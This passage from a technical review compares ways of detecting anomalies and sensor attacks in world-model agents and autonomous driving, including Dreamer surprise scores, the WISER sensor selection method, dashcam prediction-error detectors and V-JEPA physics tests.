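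Zollicoffer and colleagues claim that their two methods had higher AUCs than RIQN in all the Atari and MiniGrid tests, but their own figures include an exception. When lava appeared around the goal in MiniGrid, surprise had an AUC of 0.732 and RIQN 0.760. Their methods still have a clear overall advantage in these two groups of tests. They also developed both methods before they found the Atari and robot variations used in the tests, which left less room to tailor the methods to those variations.

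The surprise-based KL bound was also faster, running roughly 500 times as fast as RIQN in Atari and 1,300 times as fast in the robot tasks, mainly because RIQN calculates a separate score for every feature of the observation.

Detection performance depends on the world model. On three Freeway changes, surprise in DreamerV2 had AUCs of at least 0.985. A version of the method for IRIS, a transformer-based world model, had AUCs of 0.681 to 0.876 and took up to 13 steps to respond. Zollicoffer and colleagues link this to Freeway states that were rare in IRIS's training. The bound cannot be used with DIAMOND, a diffusion model that generates the next image directly and has no latent prior or posterior to compare. For DIAMOND, they used PP-MARE instead and obtained AUCs of about 0.98.

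Zollicoffer and colleagues compared surprise with the entropy of the policy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many actions. The two were only weakly related throughout training, so entropy was not a useful substitute for surprise. An agent can act confidently in a situation that its world model failed to predict.

### The unfamiliar side of a door

A Dreamer agent collects its own training data, and as its policy improves it visits fewer kinds of states. In the MiniGrid door task, an agent that always starts on the left learns to fetch the key, open the door and go to the goal on the right. It has no reason to turn round after going through the door, so its world model has hardly any experience of the back of the door, even though it was present in the training environment.

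In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted only contact with the fake goal as a real change. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.46 for PP-MARE and 0.21 for RIQN. The bound was flagging ordinary views around the door that the agent had not learned to predict. When they trained the agent from both sides of the map, the bound's accuracy rose to 0.91.

The detector correctly flagged a view that was new to the model, but an operator looking for attacks would still call this a false alarm. The remedy also depended on knowing which view was missing, and nobody has a list of missing views for a robot in a city. Jing and Boularias (2025) describe a similar weakness in planning in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*. They argue that most current visual world models need training data that cover nearly all actions and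 states, or their predictions diverge in use.

False alarms may also cluster at the start of an episode. Surprise and PP-MARE scores tend to be higher in the first few steps, when the history is still close to its arbitrary starting value. A robot that restarts its world model after every alarm would have this problem after each restart.

### Looking sixteen steps ahead

Domberg and Schildbach use the newer DreamerV3, but they do not measure surprise. At each step their detector has the world model predict the next 16 observations, with the policy choosing an imagined action at each one. Once those 16 steps have passed, it calculates the average absolute error,

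e_t = (1/16) Σ_{i=1}^{16} | x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i} |.

It does the same for the reward. Small differences have time to grow over a long forecast, which could help detect a change like the quadruped's stiff joints. But averaging weakens the signal from a sudden fault, because the first forecast to include the fault has fifteen normal steps and only one abnormal one.

The case for the method rests on the assumption that the world model and the policy learn from the same experience. If they do, a state that the model predicts badly is probably one in which the policy is unreliable too. The detector could then trigger an emergency stop without any information about the task.

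In one simulation, a two-legged robot walked normally for 500 steps with a smoothed error of 2 or less. Domberg and Schildbach then increased gravity by 50%. The robot fell to its knees and kept trying to get up, and the error rose with each fall. The reward error also clearly increased, but some individual measurements, such as the horizontal position of the right foot, stayed close to their predicted values.

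They also tried the method on a real 600-gram quadcopter that flew around the corners of a one-metre square. Its observations were measurements of position, velocity, acceleration and rotation, not camera images. In simulation, the error stayed below 0.25 until a sudden force pushed it above 0.5. On the real drone, the error was larger and less steady throughout the flight because the simulator had not modelled the drone exactly, but a blow from a broomstick still produced a clear peak. The reward error fell slightly at that moment, so it would not have worked as an alarm.

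These are demonstrations on single runs. Domberg and Schildbach give no detection rate or false positive rate, and one well-timed blow is little evidence of how often turbulence would produce a similar peak. They also report that some changes to the simulated environments did not stand out from noise in the average error, although they often showed up in individual measurements.

After each blow, the drone's prediction error returned to its earlier level once the drone regained its balance. Something similar happened in a simulated lunar landing, where the agent received only images. A force pushed the spacecraft up and to the right while the model predicted a continued descent. Over the following steps, the predicted and observed positions moved back together as new images updated the model. An alarm may therefore have only a short time to respond to a single disturbance. Later the craft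 drifted so far to the right that it disappeared from the predicted image.

A slow change may never produce a peak. According to a summary of *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026), gradual drift in a simulated robot's sensors went from almost never detected to almost always detected over a narrow range of drift rates. In a one-legged hopping task, drift of intermediate strength made the robot fall within about 25 steps, but the detector needed about 50 steps to notice it. Drift that rose and fell in a regular wave was never detected, apparently because the world model treated it as normal variation. The drift was not an attack in this study either, but an attacker could choose such a pattern.

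### A normal pick-up with a larger error than a fault

Domberg and Schildbach's simulated robot arm produced the most difficult result for a fixed threshold. The arm has to find a ball, pick it up and hold it at a target position. It did this successfully in the first 100 steps, during which the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5. The error dropped to around 0.4 once the ball was in place. At step 480 they tripled the elbow's gear ratio, so the same command turned the joint further than before. The arm began to shake, the ball bounced around in its grip, and the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this change would also have raised a false alarm during the first 100 steps.

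The normal pick-up was harder to predict than the broken joint, so any fixed threshold low enough to catch this fault would also flag the pick-up. A threshold above 1.5 would allow the pick-up but miss the fault. The pick-up is probably hard to predict because a tiny difference in finger position at the moment of contact changes how the ball moves.

A detector could use a different threshold for each phase of the task, but it would then have to identify the current phase. When the average is too vague, Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring individual variables or groups of them. After the fault, the elbow's speed of rotation showed the largest discrepancy, and the fingertip sensors recorded rapid contacts that the model had not predicted. They also suggest weighting errors by their consequences. In a car, for instance, a sideways error might count for more than an error along the direction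 of travel, which a driver or controller can correct more easily. Such weighting requires some of the task knowledge that their method was meant to do without.

A third approach scales each error by how uncertain the prediction was. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) describes a model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every part of a robot's next state, then divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. To use invented values, suppose the arm's model had predicted a standard deviation of 1.0 during the pick-up and 0.25 while holding the ball. The scaled errors would be 1.5 for the pick-up and 4 for the fault, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. Nobody has reported this calculation for the arm.

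Scaling the prediction error by the model's uncertainty only works if the model is uncertain at the right times. Cao and Bansal's ensemble was too certain in the slippery zone, so the scaled error there would have been large enough to cause a false alarm. Too much uncertainty is more useful to an attacker, because an altered image that makes the model very uncertain would lower its own error score.

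Surprise makes a similar allowance through the width of the prior, which is one reason to prefer it to raw prediction error. Zollicoffer and colleagues later used surprise to reject noisy sensor input in simulated driving.

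## World-model surprise in simulated driving

Zollicoffer and colleagues' driving method, WISER, uses a world model to choose which sensor data should reach the policy. It therefore works more like Lin and colleagues' replacement of Atari frames than like an alarm. Zollicoffer's group tested it in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that penalize unsafe behaviour.

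In both simulators, the researchers added random noise, glare and similar faults to the sensor data, but they did not simulate an adversary. In the tests with several sensors, they always left at least one sensor unaffected. An attacker wouldn't have to do that, and could also choose an alteration that causes little surprise.

### Choosing the least surprising sensors

DreamerV3 normally merges the data from all sensors into one encoded observation. If glare whitens one camera image, the merged observation changes as well, and so does the latent state that the policy acts on. WISER instead looks for the subset of sensors, S, with the lowest surprise:

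S* = argmin_S KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t^S) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)],

where x_t^S is the observation encoded from the sensors in S alone. The policy then acts on a latent state drawn from the posterior for that subset.

Seven sensors have 127 non-empty subsets. To avoid testing them all at every step, WISER takes a shortcut:

1. It calculates the surprise for each sensor alone, with all the others blanked out.
2. It ranks the sensors from most to least surprising.
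3. It starts again with all the sensors and blanks them out in that order, one more each time, recalculating the surprise as it goes.
4. It keeps the latent state with the lowest surprise among all those it has calculated.

The shortcut takes about 14 calculations instead of 127. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search in CARLA and found that the driving scores were usually close.

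Blanking out a sensor can itself cause surprise if the model was never trained on missing inputs. The agents were therefore trained with random sets of sensors blanked out, but never all of them at once. They learned more slowly at first, but their final scores were similar or slightly better.

Zollicoffer and colleagues describe sensor selection as a response to abnormally high surprise, but their published algorithm has no threshold. It also never tests the full set of sensors, so it drops at least one even when all are working. An engineer can mark some sensors as required.

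### Up to five failed sensors

The CARLA agent had seven inputs: a front camera, a LiDAR, a collision detector and four overhead views. The overhead views show things like the road layout, nearby vehicles, traffic signals and the planned route. The simulator draws these views directly, but a real car would have to build them from its cameras and LiDAR, so a fault in one camera could affect several views.

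The agent had to obey a stop sign, turn right or drive on a four-lane road while zero to five of its sensors failed. Each test used one of four faults:

- Gaussian noise changes pixel values at random.
- Glare whitens the whole frame.
- Jitter shifts the contrast or brightness at random.
- Latency repeats old frames for several steps.

The combinations of task, fault and number of failed sensors made 72 settings. Zollicoffer and colleagues ran each agent for 15,000 steps per setting, and its actions affected what it observed next. They compared WISER with an ordinary DreamerV3 agent, one trained on data containing Gaussian noise, and a Random Masked Encoder, which trains with missing sensors but cannot choose which to drop.

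As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to around zero or below. WISER had the highest scores overall, and they declined only mildly. Under Gaussian noise, it did about as well as the agent trained on that noise. The Random Masked Encoder remained sensitive to glare and latency, which suggests that WISER's advantage came from choosing which sensors to use and not just from training with some of them missing.

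Latency is the fault most like an attack, because an adversary could replay old frames that each look normal. All the agents did worse under latency, although WISER's scores stayed positive. As latency increased, exhaustive search declined in much the same way as WISER, so the problem probably lies in using surprise to detect old frames, not in WISER's shortcut.

In Safety Gymnasium, agents with three overlapping camera views steered a simple robot or a car to a goal, or pressed buttons, while avoiding hazards. The faults were Gaussian noise, jitter, glare and occlusion (masking random parts of the image). WISER again had the highest scores under faults, but Zollicoffer and colleagues call its ratio of score to safety cost only "competitive". The evidence that it completes tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so more safely.

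These scores also measure detection only indirectly. If WISER drops a healthy sensor while others show the same road, the score may not change, so the experiments don't establish a false positive rate.

### Rejecting the only image

An agent with one sensor has no alternative view to switch to. WISER can accept the image, clean it, or ignore it and let the agent act on the world model's prediction. In the main experiments, this decision depends on reconstruction error, not surprise. The model encodes the image with an empty history, h_0, decodes it again and averages the absolute difference over all N pixels:

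M(x_t) = (1/N) Σ_i | x_t,i − x̂_t,i |.

Zollicoffer and colleagues set the threshold five standard deviations from the average error in normal driving. If an image's error exceeds it, WISER reconstructs the image again, this time using the history, and tests the cleaned version. If that version also fails, the agent continues from the latent state that its world model predicted. This prediction can drift away from the real scene, so the agent resets its history when it accepts an image again.

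The score ignores the history, so it measures how well the model can reproduce an image, not whether the image follows from the previous one. This may help when a pedestrian suddenly steps out, because a model that has learned to reconstruct pedestrians shouldn't reject the image just because the pedestrian is new. However, a realistic fake pedestrian could pass for the same reason.

The single-sensor tests in CARLA used Gaussian noise, glare, jitter, occlusion and chromatic aberration, which shifts the colour channels apart. They compared WISER with ordinary DreamerV3, an agent with a median filter, and HRSSM, a world model designed to suppress irrelevant noise. WISER scored highest on the four-lane road for all the noise types tested. For every method, corrupting a larger share of frames generally did more harm than making the corruption stronger.

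Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other rejection scores. One was surprise. The other came from ResNet-18, an image classifier that they trained on 200,000 images to recognize Gaussian noise. These are the average driving scores on the four-lane road with 75% of frames corrupted:

| Corruption | Surprise | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 242 | 572 |
| Occlusion | 276 | 484 |
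| Chromatic aberration | 106 | −188 |
| Jitter | 72 | −466 |
| Glare | 100 | −578 |

The classifier did much better than surprise on the noise it was trained on and on occlusion, but it failed badly on the other three faults. Surprise worked better on unfamiliar faults, but its results were erratic, with a reported spread larger than the average score in every row.

The researchers also applied rejection to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a diffusion video model. Surprise is unavailable for this model, as it was for DIAMOND, so they measured the squared difference between an input frame and the next frame Cosmos generated from it. They corrupted 75% of an input video and scored the quality of the video Cosmos produced. Rejection raised the average score from 0.755 to 0.810, with the largest gain under jitter and the smallest under occlusion. The video showed a robot arm pouring a drink, and no agent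 acted on the predictions, so the result has little bearing on driving.

### When the surprising sensor is correct

WISER's sensor selection is risky when something unexpected really happens. In an invented example, a world model gives a probability of 0.05 that a pedestrian is in the lane. A woman then steps out from behind a parked van. The camera has a clear view of her, and its image alone would raise the probability to 0.90. Few LiDAR points reach her, so the LiDAR alone would raise it only to 0.10. The surprise is about 2.38 for the camera and 0.02 for the LiDAR. WISER would therefore select the LiDAR, which has the lower surprise, and the policy would act as if the lane were probably clear.

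The numbers could be the same if an attacker had inserted a fake pedestrian into the camera image, and in that case ignoring the camera's input would be right. To tell the two cases apart, the car would need other evidence, such as whether the van was blocking the LiDAR's view.

In a hiding attack, the attacker may remove a real pedestrian from the camera image, so that the image matches the prediction of a clear lane. If the LiDAR detects the pedestrian, its reading is the surprising one, and WISER may drop the LiDAR instead of the camera.

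Choosing the lowest surprise also favours sensors that provide little information. If a model's inferences are exact, its average surprise equals the mutual information between the latent state and the sensor data, which measures how much the data reveal about the state. For two sensors, given the same history,

I(z; x¹, x²) = I(z; x¹) + I(z; x² | x¹).

The last term is never negative, so dropping a sensor never increases the average surprise. A collision detector would cause almost no surprise on an ordinary drive, although it cannot show the road ahead. Learned models are not exact, and WISER's driving scores suggest it kept sensors that were informative enough for the tasks. Requiring the camera or LiDAR would reduce the risk of keeping only uninformative sensors, but WISER could then no longer drop the required sensor under attack.

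Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a real but unfamiliar event, of the kind a car accident or blockade causes. With no special response, the agent failed every time. When they prescribed a conservative response, such as pulling over or redirecting the car, it failed 63.29% of the time. The failure rate fell to 7.69% when their method also protected the latent state. Unfamiliar observations can evidently disrupt even a simple manoeuvre, so rejecting them may help a car carry out a prescribed response.

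### Obstacles fade from imagined states

How long a car can safely drive on its own predictions depends on what information those predictions preserve. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured this for obstacles in the CARLA simulator. They trained a world model similar to Dreamer's on 96,000 frames of expert driving, along with a probe, a small network that estimates from the latent state whether an obstacle is present.

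They took 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without, and started the world model from the latent state it had inferred from the real observations. The model then predicted up to 15 steps ahead without any new images. They applied the same probe to the latent state at each step.

| Latent state | Probe AUC |
|---|---|
| After seeing the current image | 0.851 |
| 1 step predicted | 0.788 |
| 5 steps predicted | 0.768 |
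| 10 steps predicted | 0.742 |
| 15 steps predicted | 0.707 |

The first step caused the largest drop. The simulator ran at 20 frames per second, so if each step covers one frame, the whole decline took three quarters of a second. In this test the obstacle was already in the starting state. A pedestrian who appears after a car has begun rejecting images would be missing from its predictions, unless the model happened to generate one.

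Kwon and colleagues used a planner that compares possible actions by predicting their results. When the simulator supplied the exact positions of obstacles, the car avoided all 28. Without that information and the rules that depended on it, the car avoided none of the nine obstacles on one route, although its average distance from the lane centre was only 0.28 metres. A car that keeps its lane well using predicted states may therefore still fail to avoid obstacles.

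The model's uncertainty did not provide a warning either, because all five predictors lost the obstacle in the same way. Disagreement among them separated sequences with obstacles from those without at an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

This was a case study of one model trained from a single random seed, with static obstacles and no attacker. The probe was also trained only on states inferred with an image, so some of the decline may come from applying it to predicted states. Kwon and colleagues argue that this mismatch would cause one constant drop, not a steady decline, but it could cause a steady decline if predicted states become less like the probe's training data with every step. They propose training a new probe on predicted states to resolve this. The zero avoidance rate doesn't depend on the probe, but it could have other causes, since Kwon and colleagues removed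 six aids to obstacle avoidance at once.

### Finding unusual objects on the road

Two researchers in Karlsruhe used world models to look for real but unusual events that WISER might discard. In *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models*, Ollick (2024) built a detector on MUVO, a driving world model that takes camera images, LiDAR data and the car's actions as input. The detector compares MUVO's prediction of the next image with the image the camera then records.

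The detector can measure the difference between the predicted and observed frames in several ways. Absolute error grows in proportion to each pixel difference, while squared error gives extra weight to large ones. The structural similarity index compares local patterns such as texture. A perceptual metric compares features from a pretrained image network, so it responds more to the content of the scene than to individual pixels.

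A second network, U2Seg, divides the image into objects without human labels, and the detector gives each object its own anomaly score. This can make small objects much easier to find. Suppose an animal covers 1% of an image and has an average error of 0.5, while the rest of the image has an average error of 0.05. The average for the whole image is 0.0545, barely above the background, so the animal could be hard to detect without a separate score.

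Ollick gives an animal crossing the street as an example of something a car must not overlook. This work therefore targeted unusual driving situations rather than attacks on perception.

The detector in Bogdoll's *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also learns what is normal from unlabelled camera and LiDAR data. Bogdoll created the anomalies in a simulator because staging them on real roads is often dangerous or impossible. He also proposes adding detected anomalies to later training data so that the detector learns to treat them as normal. This could reduce repeated false alarms, provided the added data contains no attacks.

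Bogdoll's other detector compares two models trained for the same task by different methods and treats disagreement between them as a sign of failure. On real driving data, it found systematic failures most often in scenes that seemed normal, so a search for unusual scenes would probably miss many of them.

### A detector trained on attacks

By contrast, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, trained a detector on examples of attacks. They simulated three attacks on cameras in CARLA:

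- Poltergeist uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabilizer, which blurs the picture.
- Electromagnetic interference adds coloured strips to the image.
- A digital attack called SNAL adds a small perturbation that makes object detectors report ghost objects.

They first measured how much the attacks harmed two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack, 0.13 when Poltergeist blurred every frame, and 36 when it blurred one frame in 11, or about two frames per second. Transfuser also used an unattacked LiDAR, but combining its data with the attacked camera's did not protect the agent. This supports WISER's idea of choosing between sensors, although nobody has reported testing WISER against these attacks.

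The AD2 detector classifies the current camera images as normal or as one of the three attacks, without predicting the next frame. It uses attention, a way for a neural network to relate different parts of its input, to compare images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments. Both Poltergeist and WISER's latency fault involve changes over time, but AD2 could learn to recognize blur directly, whereas a prediction-based detector has to compare the blurred image with the one it expected.

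Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 pairs of successive moments from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It classified every test pair correctly, while CyberDet, a larger supervised detector, reached 98.1%. Kernel PCA, an anomaly detector that isn't trained on attacks, separated the blurred images perfectly but had an AUC of 0.5 for SNAL, no better than chance. The small perturbations that create ghost objects were apparently hard to distinguish from ordinary variation without examples to learn from.

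The perfect score covers only the three attacks AD2 was trained on, and it may not carry over to others. In WISER's comparison, ResNet-18 also did well on the noise it was trained on but failed on glare and jitter. A more useful test would be to leave one attack out of AD2's training and check whether it still detects that attack.

The test produced no false alarms on 1,780 normal pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, or about two false alarms a minute at 20 frames per second. The pairs all came from one route, so they provide less evidence than 1,780 independent scenes would.

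Sahu and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about AD2, and left adaptive attacks for future work. They argue that such attacks would require very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which are difficult to produce amid background interference. This is plausible for Poltergeist and electromagnetic interference, but it does not apply to SNAL. An adversary who can already alter the digital image could search for a perturbation that misleads both the driving agent and AD2.

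## Predicting dashcam video in pixels, boxes and learned features

Unlike the clean images from simulators, dashcam video from a real car has shake, glare and a constantly moving background. Most measurements of prediction error on such video come from work on road accidents, in which researchers train a predictor on ordinary driving and treat large errors as signs of a crash. The tests below used accidents, unusual traffic or staged physical impossibilities, with no attacker, so they measure what raises the error on unaltered video.

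### Four losses for a fixed camera

The usual starting point is the surveillance-video detector by Liu and colleagues, which scores each predicted frame by its PSNR. Squared pixel error alone tends to produce blurred predictions, so they trained their network on a weighted sum of four losses, with weights of roughly

L = L_int + L_grad + 2 L_flow + 0.05 L_adv.

- L_int is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels.
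- L_grad compares the differences between neighbouring pixels, which sharpens edges.
- L_flow compares optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved since the last frame.
- L_adv comes from a second network that learns to distinguish predicted frames from real ones.

The AUC on Avenue, a set of campus videos with 47 abnormal events, was 0.820 with the first loss alone and 0.849 with all four. The AUC on Ped1, a set of pedestrian videos in which bicycles and cars count as abnormal, was 0.831.

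Liu and colleagues also made a small set of videos in which a pedestrian reaches a crossroads and may go either way. The PSNR dipped when the pedestrian chose a direction and recovered soon afterwards, but it stayed low when a truck drove in and hit the pedestrian. The AUC on this set was 0.989, and they concluded that harmless uncertainty does not affect their method much. An operator could therefore ignore short dips, but a fake car inserted into a single frame would also cause a short dip.

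The next frame may also be too easy to predict. *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows examples from fixed cameras in which abnormal events barely stood out when the model predicted one frame ahead, but became clearer when it predicted further ahead, up to ten frames. The paper also warns that a predictor given several past frames can continue an abnormal motion already present in them. The Atari predictor may have copied fixed patterns in a similar way.

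### How a moving camera raises pixel error

When a camera is fixed, the next frame is mostly a copy of the last one, but when the camera is on a moving car, almost every pixel changes, by an amount that depends on the distance to whatever it shows.

Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the car moves one metre per frame. A post four metres to the side shifts by about 44 pixels if it is ten metres ahead, but by less than two if it is 50 metres ahead. If the predictor misjudges the speed by 5%, it puts the nearer post about two pixels from its true position, and the pixels along the post's edges are wrong by the full contrast between post and background.

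When a car turns, its camera captures scenery that no past frame contains. If the car turns at ten degrees per second and the camera records ten frames per second, each frame adds a new strip about 24 pixels wide at one side, roughly 2% of a 1,280-pixel-wide image. Driving past a parked van similarly reveals the street behind it. The predictor can estimate that the strip will contain more wall or more hedge, but not where the windows will be.

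Lighting changes can affect the whole frame. The table compares three sources of error, using invented values on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Each PSNR is for a frame that is otherwise predicted perfectly.

| Source | Share of image | Error per pixel | Mean squared error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure changes at a tunnel exit | 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20 dB |
| Turn reveals a new strip | 2% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 23 dB |
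| Fake car appears in the distance | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.00125 | 29 dB |

The fake car causes the smallest error, an eighth of that from the tunnel. Rough roads also add error. *Anomalous Motion Detection on Highway Using Deep Learning* (2020), which introduces a test set of highway dashcam videos, notes that bumps and cracks briefly shake the picture even in clips chosen for good light and weather.

### Next-frame error on DoTA

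Yao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *When, Where, and What?*, collected 4,677 accident videos from YouTube to measure accident detection on real dashcam footage. Their benchmark, DoTA (Detection of Traffic Anomaly), has 731,932 frames at ten frames per second. Three people annotated each video, marking the accident's start as the point where it became inevitable. The predictors trained only on the frames before that point in 3,275 of the videos.

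Liu and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.675 on DoTA, compared with 0.728 to 0.954 on the fixed-camera datasets. Camera motion may not explain the whole gap, because the events also differ. For example, a collision between two distant cars is harder to see than a bicycle on a footpath.

An AUC of 0.675 is low for an alarm. If the scores of normal and accident frames were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal frames would catch only about 16% of accident frames. At ten frames per second, this threshold would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

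Yao and colleagues also checked where in the picture the errors occurred, and found high errors on trees and other background. For each correctly flagged frame, they calculated the share of the total error that fell inside the boxes around the vehicles or people in the accident. Weighting the detections by this share gives a second measure, STAUC, which cannot exceed the AUC. Liu and colleagues' method had an STAUC of 0.244, so much of the error it used to detect accidents fell outside those boxes.

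They then masked out everything except detected objects. The STAUC rose to 0.421, but the AUC fell to 0.648, so the background had apparently been helping the AUC. The results by type of accident suggest why. Masking lowered the AUC in five of the six categories that involved the dashcam's own car, and raised it slightly in six of the eight that didn't. When a car swerves or is hit, its whole view jerks, which raises the error across the frame. Hard braking or a pothole could also raise it.

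### Forecasting boxes

A year earlier, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Traffic Accident Detection in First-Person Videos*, had argued that an accident detector has no need to predict houses and billboards. Their method, future object localization, predicts only where the boxes around road users will be:

1. An object detector and a tracker give each road user a box, described by its centre, width and height in pixels.
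2. A recurrent network updates its memory of that road user from the current box and the optical flow inside it.
3. Another network forecasts how the dashcam's own car will move and turn.
4. A decoder combines the two and outputs the road user's box for each of the next few frames.

The forecasts cover about half a second, according to the survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* (2023). Training used 79,991 frames of normal driving and needed no accident labels. For testing, Yao and colleagues collected 1,500 accident videos totaling 128,175 frames.

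They proposed three scores. The first averages the earlier forecasts for the current frame into one box per road user, then computes one minus the intersection over union (IoU) of that box and the observed one. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The second score merges all the predicted boxes into one mask and all the observed boxes into another, then computes one minus the IoU of the two masks, so it doesn't need to match individual objects.

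The third score measures how much forecasts of the same frame differ when they are made at different times. For the current frame t, the system has one forecast from t−1, another from t−2, and so on. For each road user, it computes the standard deviation of these forecasts for each of the four box values and keeps the largest. It then averages the results over all road users.

Suppose five successive forecasts put the centre of a van at 400, 402, 401, 399 and 400 pixels from the left edge. Their standard deviation is about 1. If the van starts to swerve, each new forecast takes the latest movement into account, and the five might be 400, 402, 430, 455 and 470, with a standard deviation of about 28. Strictly, the score isn't a prediction error, because it doesn't compare a forecast with the box observed at t. It therefore still works when a crash deforms a car so badly that the detector loses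 it.

DoTA allows a direct comparison with pixel prediction:

| Method | AUC | STAUC |
|---|---|---|
| Next-frame prediction, all pixels | 0.675 | 0.244 |
| Next-frame prediction, objects only | 0.648 | 0.421 |
| Box forecasts, disagreement | 0.692 | 0.433 |
| Box forecasts with clusters of normal motion | 0.697 | 0.437 |
| Average of the second and fourth methods | 0.730 | 0.485 |
| Classifier trained on labelled accidents | 0.780 | – |

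Boxes locate the accident much better than whole-frame pixel error, but they raise the AUC by only about 0.02. They remove the background but add errors from the object detector and tracker. Yao and colleagues note that pedestrians often disappear behind the vehicle that hits them, and that the detector typically misses traffic cones and other obstacles. They also left out test videos that had no annotated objects or an unknown type of accident. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) later kept all the test videos because a detector has to cope with any driving situation.

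When the detector loses a road user, the tracker uses its own earlier forecast as the current position and continues from there. This is sensible when a car passes behind a lorry, but it is a bigger problem for detecting attacks than accidents. A patch that makes the detector miss a car creates the same kind of gap, and the tracker fills it with smooth forecasts, so the disagreement score stays low. The first score ignores untracked objects altogether.

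The mask score, 1 − IoU, should rise when an attack hides or adds an object. If the system predicts two boxes of equal size and observes only one, the IoU and the score are both 0.5. If a ghost object of the same size appears beside two correctly predicted cars, the IoU would be 2/3 and the score about 0.33. Ordinary traffic would produce the same scores, 0.33 when a real car comes out of a side street and 0.5 when one disappears behind a lorry.

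### Correct accident alarms are false attack alarms

In DoTA, an alarm is correct when two vehicles collide, but in attack detection it would be a false alarm, because the camera has recorded the collision accurately. The better a score detects accidents, the more false alarms it causes when used to look for attacks. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, a threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames would also give them on about 22% of accident frames with the combined method (AUC 0.730).

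The two alarms also call for opposite responses, because an accident warning is a reason to act on what the camera shows, while an attack warning is a reason to rely on it less.

False alarms would begin before the impact. *DoTA* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which gives a later account of the method, describes inconsistent forecasts as a sign that an anomaly has happened or is about to happen. Early warning helps avoid accidents, but in attack detection it only makes the false alarm start sooner. Near misses also cause alarms. In one DoTA video, a silver car brakes to avoid a black car turning into its lane, and all the methods shown gave high scores before any accident had begun.

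Some benchmarks count such manoeuvres as anomalies. Of the 25 abnormal test videos in the highway set, 13 show a vehicle merging too closely and only five show an accident. A detector that did well on this set would be a poor choice for finding attacks in heavy traffic.

A prediction error that rose only for physically impossible events could separate many attacks from accidents. An attack can make a car seem to appear from nothing in the middle of an empty lane, which breaks the laws of physics. A real crash obeys them, since both cars were there beforehand and neither passes through the other.

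### Impossible events and V-JEPA

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of separation with V-JEPA, a video model from Meta. V-JEPA's encoder turns video into lists of features. During training, large blocks of the video are hidden, and a predictor predicts their features. A slowly updated copy of the encoder supplies the correct features. Because the model doesn't have to reproduce pixels, the encoder can drop detail that is hard to predict, such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree.

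For the physics tests, the model sees C frames and predicts the features of the next M. With f for the encoder, g for its slowly updated copy and P for the predictor, the error is

e_t = ‖ P(f(past C frames)) − g(next M frames) ‖₁,

where g also sees the past frames but only its features for the future ones count. Garrido and colleagues call this distance "surprise", but it is an ordinary prediction error, unlike the KL divergence in Dreamer.

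The test is borrowed from research on infants. Two videos are the same except that something impossible happens in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and being gone when the screen lifts. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which contains real videos. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks.

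The results varied with the type of violation. On IntPhys, a smaller V-JEPA reached 85.7% accuracy for objects that vanish or appear from nothing, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. In the GRASP tests, it did not do significantly better than untrained networks on changes of colour, objects passing through each other or collisions. This is a problem on the road, because a model that predicts collisions poorly could make as large an error on a real crash as on an impossible one. Hristov and colleagues' test suggests the same problem, since a V-JEPA 2 model's error rose whenever a falling sphere stopped.

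### From matched pairs to a single video

A car has no attack-free video of the same journey for comparison, so it would have to judge a single video. Garrido and colleagues tested this on IntPhys. For vanishing and appearing objects, the average error over a video was 0.57 when the event was impossible and 0.56 when it was possible, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, the paper's test statistics imply an AUC of about 0.66. Using each video's highest error instead of its average raises the AUC to about 0.86, because the highest error depends more on one extreme moment and less on how difficult the whole scene is to predict.

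But harmless events can also raise the highest error. Garrido and colleagues report that an object entering the scene causes a spike. On IntPhys, they suppress such spikes by repeating each prediction with different numbers of past frames and keeping the lowest error. New objects enter a driver's view all the time. An attacker could also make a fake car appear at the edge of the picture or from behind a lorry, where a real car might appear, so its appearance would break no physical law.

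*IntPhys 2*, a harder benchmark from the same company, undermined the high scores. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and both fixed and moving cameras. These are accuracies on matched pairs for the models and on single videos for people:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA (features) | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 (features) | 87.2% | 57.5% |
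| Cosmos (compressed pixels) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

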